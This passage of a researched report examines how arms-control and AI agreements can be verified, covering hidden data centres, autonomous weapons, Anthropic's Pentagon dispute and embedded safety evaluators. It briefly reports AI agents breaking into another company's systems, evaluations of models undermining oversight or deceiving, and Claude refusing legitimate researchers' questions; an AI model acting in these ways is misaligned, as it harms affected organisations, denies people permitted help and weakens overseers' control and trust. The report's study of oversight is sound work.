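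Once the cluster was running, it would be hard to detect. By the study's rough calculation, a current of only 0.17 metres per second would limit the sea's warming to 0.3 degrees Celsius, which is within natural variation, but calm water could warm by 0.7 to 2.4 degrees. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers from about 5 to 20 kilometres away, so the microphones would probably have to be inside the other country's territorial waters. Ships' generators and wind farms make the same hum.

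Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables needed. Satellites can track these ships' movements. A cable laid before the agreement might escape suspicion, but frequent repair visits would probably still reveal the site.

Teague and colleagues conclude that such a scheme is possible but unlikely, because a cheating party would find it easier to use a mine or a building that looks like a factory. This is only partly reassuring, since inspectors would still have to find the mine or the disguised building.

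### Inspections without an accusation

Satellite images and informants' reports usually raise only a suspicion, which someone then has to check on site. Under the MIRI draft, a party can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another country. But the draft's executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so China could block an inspection in China. The draft also limits inspections to 20 a year in any one country.

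In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 proposal published by Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that states don't request challenge inspections when the suspect has a great power as its patron. They propose that an international body monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. An anomaly in the data would automatically trigger an inspection, so no state would have to request one.

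Automatic inspections would spare small states from accusing a great power's ally, and might seem less hostile to the country inspected. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues give no cases or figures to support their claim about patrons. States might have other reasons for not requesting an inspection, such as protecting an informant. A powerful country could also still refuse to let inspectors in, even if the inspection were automatic.

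False alarms are another difficulty. If 1,000 sites had a steady load above 10 MW and only one were a secret data centre, an alarm that wrongly flagged 5 percent of the innocent sites would send inspectors to about 50 smelters, cryptocurrency mines and the like. At 20 inspections a year, visiting them all would take two and a half years. Much of the data would also come from the countries under suspicion, which could alter it or learn to stay just below the trigger. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet worked out how to calibrate the triggers.

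### What a party can find out on its own

Without an agreement, a party can still use its national technical means, recruit spies, take in defectors and study its own companies' export records. But surveillance flights need permission to enter the other country's airspace, and reliable electricity data requires the cooperation of that country's utilities.

This evidence is strongest for very large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they can't rule it out. A determined state would have a better chance of hiding 10,000. The evidence also shows more about what a country has built than about how it uses it. Epoch admits on its website, quoted by 404 Media, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it. Two rivals without inspectors could therefore check a freeze on building huge data centres much better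 than a limit on training runs.

They could make this surveillance more effective without letting inspectors in, by promising not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide things from them. In a database of 33 arms control treaties, the Uppsala researchers found ten promises of non-interference and seven bans on concealment, all in agreements between two states. The MIRI draft includes both. If China accepted a ban on concealment and then put a roof over a building site to hide it from satellites, the roof would be a breach, whatever was underneath.

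## Checking human control of military AI

The wreck of a truck doesn't show whether an officer or a drone's software chose to attack it, so sharper satellite images wouldn't help. Public information doesn't always show how much humans were involved in a particular strike, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

The only difference between a weapon that needs human approval to attack and one that doesn't may be a software switch. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013), two physicists who favour a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, point out that even a "semi-autonomous" weapon may find, track and rank targets on its own and need a person only to give the signal. They think it is virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and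 they expect armies to find the attempt far too intrusive.

A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a vehicle has room for a crew. But drones cause an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), so few armies are likely to give them up.

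Radio signals offer partial evidence of whether a person is controlling a drone. If a drone turns towards a new target while jammers are blocking every link to its operator, it is probably selecting the target itself. But a drone with a working link may also be selecting its own targets, and nobody outside the unit would know.

### One strike, five questions

In an invented case, a colonel signs an order at 14:00 allowing a drone unit to attack rocket launchers in a valley until 18:00. At 15:07 the software on one drone labels a truck a launcher with 91 percent confidence and sends a cropped image to a lieutenant supervising four drones. A 20-second countdown starts on her screen, where two other alerts are waiting. After 14 seconds she presses "approve". Half a minute later a missile hits the truck, which belongs to a well-drilling company and is carrying pipes.

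A human was involved, but that doesn't settle whether a human was in control. An agreement could ask five more precise questions.

Responsibility for a strike can be split, as when a colonel approves an operation and a lieutenant approves an attack on one truck. Gubrud and Altmann want an accountable commander and an accountable operator for each attack, though one person may fill both roles. Each would carry a physical key, and the weapon wouldn't work without it. The key requirement would be fairly easy to check, but a crew could defeat its purpose by leaving the keys in the console all day.

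**At what stage?** The colonel signed his order 67 minutes before the truck appeared. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages can't replace control while the weapon is in use. Governments don't all agree. At UN talks in September 2026, Turkey said that the text under discussion should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase, according to an automatic UN transcript. The chair of those talks said that officers have chosen the target if they have themselves identified a particular enemy formation, but that the system is choosing if they name only a category and it decides which objects belong to it. The colonel named a category, so without the lieutenant the software would have chosen the target.

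The lieutenant saw a cropped picture and a label. The full video would have shown her two men unloading pipes. Under Gubrud and Altmann's standard, a commander must hold fire unless they can tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, or even on preprocessed data. This strike clearly fails that standard. Taken literally, the standard would also rule out many other strikes, since modern sensors process their data before anyone sees a picture. A more practical rule might list what the screen must show, such as a minute of uncropped video.

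The operator took 14 seconds to decide, with two more alerts waiting. A minimum decision time is easy to write down and log, but an operator can spend it looking at another screen. Limiting the number of weapons one person supervises would probably do more for her attention. It would also slow the unit down, so armies may resist it. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells, because no person could react in time.

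**Could the lieutenant refuse?** The drone needs her consent if it holds fire when the countdown reaches zero, but she has only a veto if it fires at zero. She pressed the button, so the missile would have hit the truck at the same moment under either setting. Even where the drone needs her consent, her superiors can discourage refusals, for instance by demanding a written explanation for each one. Her record over several months would be more revealing than any one strike. If she approved all 300 recommendations, either the software was excellent or she had little real say.

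### Whether people overrule the machine

An officer with enough time and information may still defer to the software. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) studied this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers.

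The participants' willingness to follow the AI depended on how much they knew about the technology. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, but this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make operators worse at checking the software than they would be with no training.

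Trained officers may not behave the same way as the participants, who were members of the public and would not cause any deaths if they misidentified an aircraft. An officer might be more sceptical of the machine, or might follow it more readily with a commander waiting for an answer.

An army could plant errors in exercises to measure how far its operators defer to the software. If 20 of 200 recommendations were deliberately wrong, an operator who rejected 15 of the 20 would be exercising more control than one who rejected two. A rival would learn the result only if the army shared it, and the army could prepare its best crews for the test.

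### Sealing a record of each attack

Since nobody can prove in advance that a weapon has no autonomous option, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards whether a person controlled a particular attack. Their method uses hashes, the short codes with which inspectors could also detect changes to a data centre's records. Applied to the lieutenant's strike, it would work like this:

1. When she presses "approve", the console saves the data from the moments before. The record could include what her screen showed, the commands she gave, a video of her hands on the controls, and codes identifying her and her commander.
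2. A device on the console calculates a hash of the record and stamps it with the time, 15:07:14. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its hardware and software are open to examination.
3. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the drone. That box stores them and separately logs the launch of the missile at 15:07:16.
4. The army keeps the record itself. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit from time to time, check the boxes and download the hashes and times.
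5. If there is enough evidence to suspect that software chose the truck, the organisation asks for the record of that attack. It calculates the hash again and compares it with the one it already holds.

A match proves that nobody has altered the record since 15:07:14, so the army can't have made up the approving lieutenant after it was accused. The two times also show that the approval came before the launch. If the launch had come first, the army would have to explain why.

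But the order of events doesn't prove that one caused the other, since the drone might have been about to fire anyway. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command, and say only that their evidence would be hard to forge. AI that generates realistic video has made forgery easier since 2013. If the army's software faked the video and the button press before the console sealed them, the record would still pass, because a hash shows only that a record hasn't changed since it was sealed. A recording also can't show whether the lieutenant thought about the truck or simply trusted the label.

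The scheme has practical problems too. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its glass box, so it would have to transmit the log first, perhaps despite jamming. An unregistered drone has no box. Gubrud and Altmann would let an army disclose only selected details, but a single hash can confirm only a complete file. To reveal the commands without the video, the console would need to hash each part separately.

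Anyone who stole the inspectors' database could learn how often a unit attacked and when, because it would contain times as well as hashes. They believe a thief would find only gibberish, but that is true only of the hashes. The times would be useful to an enemy, so the boxes would have to encrypt them or the inspectors would have to collect them late.

*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, by Gubrud and Altmann, makes the records part of a wider system. Inspectors would routinely visit the places where armies develop, test, store and use remotely operated or nearly autonomous weapons, and national intelligence agencies would look for any secret programme large enough to be a strategic threat. The aim is to make cheating riskier than its "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits" could justify. Those benefits look much less hypothetical after several years of drone warfare in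 Ukraine.

Harack and colleagues doubted that armies would reveal how a weapon's software behaves. Sealed records avoid part of that objection because they needn't contain code. But they would still show a rival how clear the army's camera images are and what its officers consider enough evidence to attack.

### Limits on target, area and time

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants human control as well, but it would also restrict what an autonomous weapon may attack, where, and for how long. It calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and on those that target people directly (ICRC, 2026).

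The ICRC proposes several limits on all other autonomous weapons. They might be allowed to attack only "military objectives by nature", which would include a tank but not a farmhouse that soldiers have occupied. Their users would have to limit the duration, area and scale of an attack, and perhaps keep the weapons away from places where civilians are present. A person would have to supervise the weapons and be able to step in and switch them off in time.

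The number of mistaken attacks depends heavily on the area and duration of the search. As a rough illustration, suppose one civilian truck an hour passes through each square kilometre of the valley, and the software mistakes 1 percent of them for rocket launchers. A drone that searches 100 square kilometres for four hours will encounter 400 trucks and attack about four by mistake. If it may search only ten square kilometres for half an hour, it will encounter five trucks, with about a one-in-twenty chance of attacking one. With the smaller search, the colonel would also have a much better idea of what he is approving, because he can look at ten square kilometres just before the launch.

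An area limit is easier to observe than an approval rule because the other side, a journalist or a commercial satellite can record where a wreck is without entering the attacker's command post. The type of target is partly visible too, although a missile may have missed its intended target. Duration is harder to check because radar may detect a drone taking off, but not when the crew handed control to the software.

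As with drone boats at sea, the limit is much easier to check if it covers every uncrewed weapon. Otherwise, when a drone hits a truck outside the permitted area, the attacker can claim that a pilot was steering the drone.

The other side also has to know where the boundary is. Navies can publish the edges of an exercise zone, but no army will announce the area it intends to attack tomorrow. It could instead give inspectors a sealed record before the attack, in the form of a hash of the permitted area and times, and reveal the details only if someone later challenged it. It would have to add a long random number to the record before hashing it, so that an enemy couldn't work out the area from the hash.

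### Geneva, Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. These countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In early September 2026, a group of government experts finished three years of work on what the chair called "elements of an instrument". The chair's summary says the group's report requires control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law. The summary appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

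The report also defines autonomous weapons by what they can do. According to the chair, their intended purpose and main function do not matter. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore seem to fall under the definition even if its crew always approved each strike. In principle, this deals with the problem of the software switch. But to check whether a weapon meets the definition, inspectors would need to know what its software can do, and Turkey put on record that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code.

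The final text does little to help those who want sealed records. It leaves out earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text. Austria, which also wants binding rules, complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

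Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important but that each state should decide what form it takes. If each army sets its own standard, which might require only a colonel's signature in the morning, an inspector can at most check whether the army follows that standard.

The review conference ended early in the morning of 21 November, the day after Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on television. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The previous month, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. But some delegations in Geneva objected even to the word "negotiate", and the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international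 'killer robots' pact* reported. Both countries argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

American doctrine is also vague about approval. Gubrud and Altmann examined an edition of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons that requires the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon to "select" the target. They ask whether that means moving a cursor onto the target or just saying "Go". The 2023 edition calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve every strike.

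Meanwhile, the United States is reorganising its forces around such weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. It will be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service will set up its own command beneath it. Chinese analysts will be able to follow the new command's budgets, bases and purchases, but they won't learn from these who approves a strike, because it could buy thousands of drones and still have an officer approve every attack.

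China welcomed the experts' report in September and asked for a next step that all parties could accept. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it had described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons in terms that cover very few weapons an army would want. Among other things, such a weapon operates without human control throughout its task and can't be stopped once it has started.

Suppose the army in the invented case removed the lieutenant's "approve" button and left her a button to abort the attack. Under the Chinese description, the drone would still be acceptable because she could stop it. The Pentagon might consider her level of judgement appropriate. The drone would also satisfy the last of Bessent's three versions of the Shenzhen understanding, because a colonel had launched the operation at 14:00.

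## Limits accepted by AI companies

Armies buy much of their AI from private companies, so a supplier can try to keep people in control through its contract, without waiting for a treaty. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tried this by insisting that the US defence department not use Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting.

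### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand that it drop the two limits, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* recounts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was too unreliable to run weapons without people. He also argued that American agencies could use AI to conduct mass surveillance legally, because the law lets them buy so much personal data. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to do either, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

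The Pentagon and Anthropic also describe the limits differently. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would be far broader than the two limits Anthropic names, and would exclude much of what a defence contractor does.

On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

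### What a supplier can see

Anthropic had little chance of catching a breach of its limits. The military used Claude on classified systems, reportedly including during the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In court the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If Anthropic couldn't reach the model on a classified network, it presumably couldn't read what officers asked it either. Anthropic did object that one possible operation would violate its terms, so it must have heard about some plans, but if it relied on the military for that information, it would learn only what the military chose to share.

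Even with complete records, an AI company might not be able to tell whether the agreed limits were followed. If an analyst asked Claude to match 10,000 phone numbers with names and addresses, Anthropic couldn't tell from the request alone whether the numbers belonged to foreign soldiers or to residents of Ohio, or whether a judge had approved the search.

A supplier can avoid the need for monitoring by training the model to refuse forbidden requests. But the model often lacks the context that makes a request acceptable, so it may also refuse harmless ones. Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency. Anthropic later resolved such problems, but the Pentagon cited them in court, arguing that soldiers could die if a model began refusing requests during an operation.

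OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. OpenAI says the agreement lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes and ties the restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons to existing law and policy. It also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and keep staff with security clearances involved. OpenAI may therefore see more of how its models are used than a supplier that only hands over a model. But if the policy changes, so do the restrictions, and the Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, which is already loose.

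### Two courts, two results

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first, which was based on a law about the risk that an "adversary" might compromise military systems. Lin found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic and had violated its right to free speech.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority didn't need to find hostile intent. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access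 to the model after delivery. It also concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements about AI safety.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No later step had been reported by the start of December. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude, but a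 contractor has to remove it only if a contracting officer says so in writing.

If a customer breaches a limit, the supplier's obvious penalty is to stop supplying the model. The Pentagon treated even the possibility of losing Claude as a danger to its operations, and the appeals court found that reasonable. Suppliers now know that insisting on a limit can lose them business with every defence contractor as well as with the Pentagon. Anthropic puts its losses at billions of dollars. It could bear them because it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, but a smaller company might have given in.

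Anthropic's refusal also restricts only the use of Claude. Michael says the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities", but an officer who wants a model without Anthropic's limits can turn to another company. The limits would restrain the Pentagon only if every capable supplier insisted on them, or if the Pentagon couldn't manage without Claude. It did rely on Claude for a while, since it used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

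### The pledge to pause

Competition also led Anthropic to drop a limit it had set on its own research. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. No other company had to stop if Anthropic did. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy so that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

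Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would help nobody if Anthropic's rivals raced ahead. The new policy adds that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks of its models and a published plan for improving its safeguards.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, welcomed the greater openness but warned that without the fixed thresholds, danger could build up slowly and never set off an alarm. A simpler objection is that the pledge mattered only when stopping was expensive, and Anthropic dropped it as competition made stopping more expensive.

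Both the company and its critics have a case. As in Gan's model, waiting while a rival advances is worse than joining the race, so even a sincere pledge to wait regardless of what the rival does is hard to keep. But the new condition is harder to check than the old one. An outsider with access could have checked whether a required safeguard was in place when training continued. Whether Anthropic has a significant lead depends partly on its rivals' unreleased models, which neither that outsider nor Anthropic can see.

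### Scores for the promises of 2023

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. They looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published about themselves up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 answers and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

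The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, where the average was 92 percent. But half the companies make no models of that kind and passed by default. The other half averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and use. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17 percent and its results section gives 23 percent, but only the first can be right. This subject had three questions, and none of the other five companies passed all three, so the average can't be above 21 percent.

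A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised public reports on just one of the eight subjects, and a company that protects its models well has a good reason not to disclose its security measures.

The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues credited Meta with protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company reported what its models can do, but such reports are also useful advertising, and the study can't show how much the companies would have done without their commitments to the White House. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty to the commitments, which were often vague and had no monitoring mechanism.

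### Evaluators inside the companies

Since then, some companies have begun to show outsiders material that they don't publish. METR's first arrangements with these companies were informal trials, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* called for formal agreements that guarantee access. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it could read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that it also saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

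In September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems, Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and a board committee and to bring in outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

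Anthropic was first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving METR staff employee-like access. Six of them have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

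OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three will examine its models, tests and safeguards for both the public and the company. The fourth, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish | Progress by the start of December 2026 |
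|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own findings, with narrow redactions that it may dispute in public | At work since October |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves | Review under way, after a pilot review of the previous report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material | Four-month pilot announced, with no start date given |
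| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training by trial and error | Terms not announced in detail | Agreement signed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Results on released models only, with redactions | Six-week pilot due to begin in early December |

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. The assessment prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds its successors, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

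OpenAI's programme falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme may satisfy the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

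### How much the evaluators can check

Evaluators may miss a serious problem if the company chooses whom they interview. Suppose ten of a company's 500 researchers know about such a problem, and the evaluators interview 50 people. If the evaluators choose the 50 at random, they have about a 65 percent chance of speaking to at least one of the ten, but that chance could be zero if the company chooses. Apollo may suggest names, but OpenAI decides which employees it may speak to, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff have to tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

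The evaluators' right to publish is also limited. Apollo can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may remove evidence from the reports to protect its secrets, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit. It is less helpful when the finding is that the company broke a promise, because the company may have ended the breach before the public hears of it.

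Several evaluators have won the right to report what a company kept from them, which is a partial remedy. Transluce will publish a list of its requests for access, showing which ones OpenAI granted. Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement, and METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions without revealing the redacted text. A refusal alone proves nothing, since the company may have a good reason for secrecy. But if the refusals all concern the same training run, readers will know to ask about that run.

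The restriction on Transluce is more serious. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about it. A requirement to test models before release also doesn't cover internal models. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so somebody outside the management will see them, but OpenAI's rivals and the public won't.

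The companies also choose their evaluators. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes one source of pressure. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften its criticism. Transluce hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms it has not yet settled with OpenAI.

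Even a fully independent evaluator with access to everything would need a promise specific enough to check. METR can judge how dangerous Anthropic's models are and how good its safeguards look, but it can't report that Anthropic broke its pledge to pause, because the pledge no longer exists. Most current assessments examine how well a company understands and manages its risks. That is useful to know, but a poor result doesn't mean the company has broken a commitment.

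Embedded evaluators would be well placed to check a more specific limit. For example, two companies could agree not to use a new model in their own research until it had passed a certain test. An evaluator with access to each company's systems could see when the model passed and when the company started using it. The evaluator would only need to tell the other company whether the limit had been kept, which would reveal very little about the model. METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each could learn whether the other was complying without sending staff into a competitor's offices. In his September essay, Amodei called on companies to coordinate the pace of development, but the only step Anthropic committed to on its own was letting in the evaluators.

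## Unclear evidence and unintended breaches

An evaluator with access to a company's systems can sometimes say definitively whether the company kept a limit. A government monitoring another usually has weaker evidence, such as a warm patch on a satellite image or an informant's story, and has to decide how much to trust it.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose the United States and China have agreed on a compute limit, and American analysts see a 5 percent chance that China is secretly breaking it. American monitoring has a 60 percent chance of raising an alarm if China is cheating and a 10 percent chance if it is complying. If an alarm comes in, the analysts should raise their estimate that China is cheating to 24 percent.

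In 1,000 situations like this, China is cheating in 50, and 30 of those produce an alarm. It is complying in the other 950, and 95 of those produce one too. Only 30 of the 125 alarms are real. The general method is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(breach | alarm) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.03 / 0.125 = 0.24

After one alarm, the chance of a breach is 24 percent. The alarm is six times as likely to sound for a cheat as for a complying party, but before it sounded, the party was 19 times as likely to be complying as cheating. If a second, independent source with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 65 percent, and a third such source would raise it to about 92 percent.

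The answer also depends on what the analysts believed beforehand. An analyst who started at 1 percent should end up at about 6 percent after one alarm, and one who started at 30 percent should end up at 72 percent. Two officials can therefore reason correctly from the same image and give the president opposite advice.

The 65 percent figure assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to err when the first does. Intelligence sources seldom meet that condition. Two agencies may have analysed the same photograph, or an informant may be repeating a rumour already printed in a newspaper. An aluminium smelter can trigger false alarms from both a heat sensor and a check of electricity records. Baker and colleagues call their six layers of checks "largely independent", but whistleblower programmes and interviews rely on the same employees, so both could fail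 if those employees are all loyal or all mistaken.

Suppose the second source usually raises an alarm when the first does, 90 percent of the time if the first alarm is true and 70 percent of the time if it is false. Two alarms then raise the chance of a breach to only 29 percent.

### The tremor of June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Both countries have signed the treaty, but neither has ratified it. DiNanno alleged that China had hidden its tests by decoupling, or setting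 off the explosions in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock.

His colleague Christopher Yeaw said on 17 February that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from around Lop Nur, China's main test site, some 450 miles away. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, as NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported.

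The treaty's organisation runs a worldwide network of sensors. On the day of DiNanno's speech, its head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test. On 17 February he said it had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a comment from a Japanese research institute, sets out both statements. They are compatible, because the network can identify tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far below that. CTBTO (2026) concluded that nobody can confidently say what caused the events from this data alone. The coordinates it gave are about 60 kilometres apart, which counts somewhat against a single explosion, although small tremors are hard to locate.

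NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found that the mix of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But earthquakes can produce a similar mix, especially when only one good station has recorded the waves, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. An American official, an international body and NORSAR all commented on the tremor, but they relied on the same station in Kazakhstan, so under Bayes' rule their comments count as much closer to one alarm than to three.

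Satellite images are a separate source of evidence, but *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the American think tank CSIS, found nothing conclusive either way. Washington may have other intelligence that it hasn't published. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States had made it up as a pretext for resuming its own tests. Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis", and DiNanno mentioned this just before he raised the Chinese tests.

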